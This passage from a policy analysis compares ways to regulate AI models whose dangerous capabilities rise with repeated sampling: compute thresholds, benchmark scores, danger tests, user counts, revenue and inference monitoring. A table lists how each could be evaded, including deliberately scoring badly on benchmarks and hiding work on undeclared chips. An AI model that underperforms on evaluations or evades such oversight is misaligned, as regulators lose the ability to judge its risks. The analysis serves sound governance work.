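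Monitoring also raises a privacy problem that training thresholds avoid. Individual requests may reveal people's health or legal problems, whereas checking a training run reveals information about a company. Token counts alone reveal much less, but the provider has to compare the requests themselves to find out whether a thousand of them were attempts at one task. Retention rules also limit what an outsider could check later. OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for 30 days by default, and customers can opt for no data retention.

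### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Registers sampling gains? | Known before release? | Can an outsider check it? | Cost | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of training and inference compute | Yes, but the weights are guesses | Only if the provider limits use | Only with the provider's logs | Low | Split one task into many requests |
| Lower line for models trained to reason | No, unless the model had this training | Yes | Yes, from training records | Low | Leave the reasoning training to someone else |
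| Separate line for post-training | No | Yes | Not for small hidden clusters | High, because of inspections and chip tracking | Train on undeclared chips |
| One score from many benchmarks | Not under the proposed test conditions | Yes, after training | Yes, by rerunning the tests | Up to about $1,000 per benchmark | Score badly on purpose |
| Danger tests at several budgets | Yes, if they include repeated attempts | Yes, after training | Yes, with access to the model | Possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars | Test with poor tools or too few attempts |
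| Number of users | No | No | Only through company reports | Low | Spread users over several versions |
| Research spending or revenue | No, but it can cover all of a company's models | Yes | Yes, from accounts | Low | Move research to another firm |
| Monitoring of inference | It counts samples, not what they achieve | No | Only with the provider's logs | Moderate, plus the loss of privacy | Use many accounts or private hardware |

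Only the tests at several sampling budgets measure what sampling adds to a dangerous ability, but they are too expensive to require for every model. A regulator therefore still needs a cheaper measure to decide which models to test. That measure could be training compute, the size of the developer, or a score on a benchmark whose test conditions allow for sampling.

### Cases A and B under the leading proposals

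In case A, the developer controls the thousand-answer mode, so it can declare the sampling budget and test the model with it before release. A regulator could buy access and repeat the tests. It is harder to make these requirements apply to a model trained with 8×10²⁴ FLOP. An entity-based rule would cover the model if its developer were large enough. To cover small developers, a regulator could ask the provider of every model above a lower compute threshold to run a short screening test in the mode that customers will get. The test would have to use few tasks, since a benchmark that costs $1,000 with one attempt per question could cost $1 million with a thousand.

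Inference monitoring would add little before release in case A, but afterward it could show whether customers were drawing far more answers than the developer had tested. If they were, the developer could lower the limit or repeat the tests with a larger budget.

In case B, a third party builds the same mode on an open-weight model. A spending test would probably miss the third party, and a count of users would include it only if it offered the system to enough people. Monitoring would also miss it if it ran the system privately on its own chips. The best remaining option is to test the model before its developer releases the parameters, using as many attempts as a realistic attacker could afford during the years the model will remain in use. The developer would have to pay for this testing even though it may gain nothing from the thousand-answer system, and the testing works only if the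 developer is willing to withhold the model when the results are bad.
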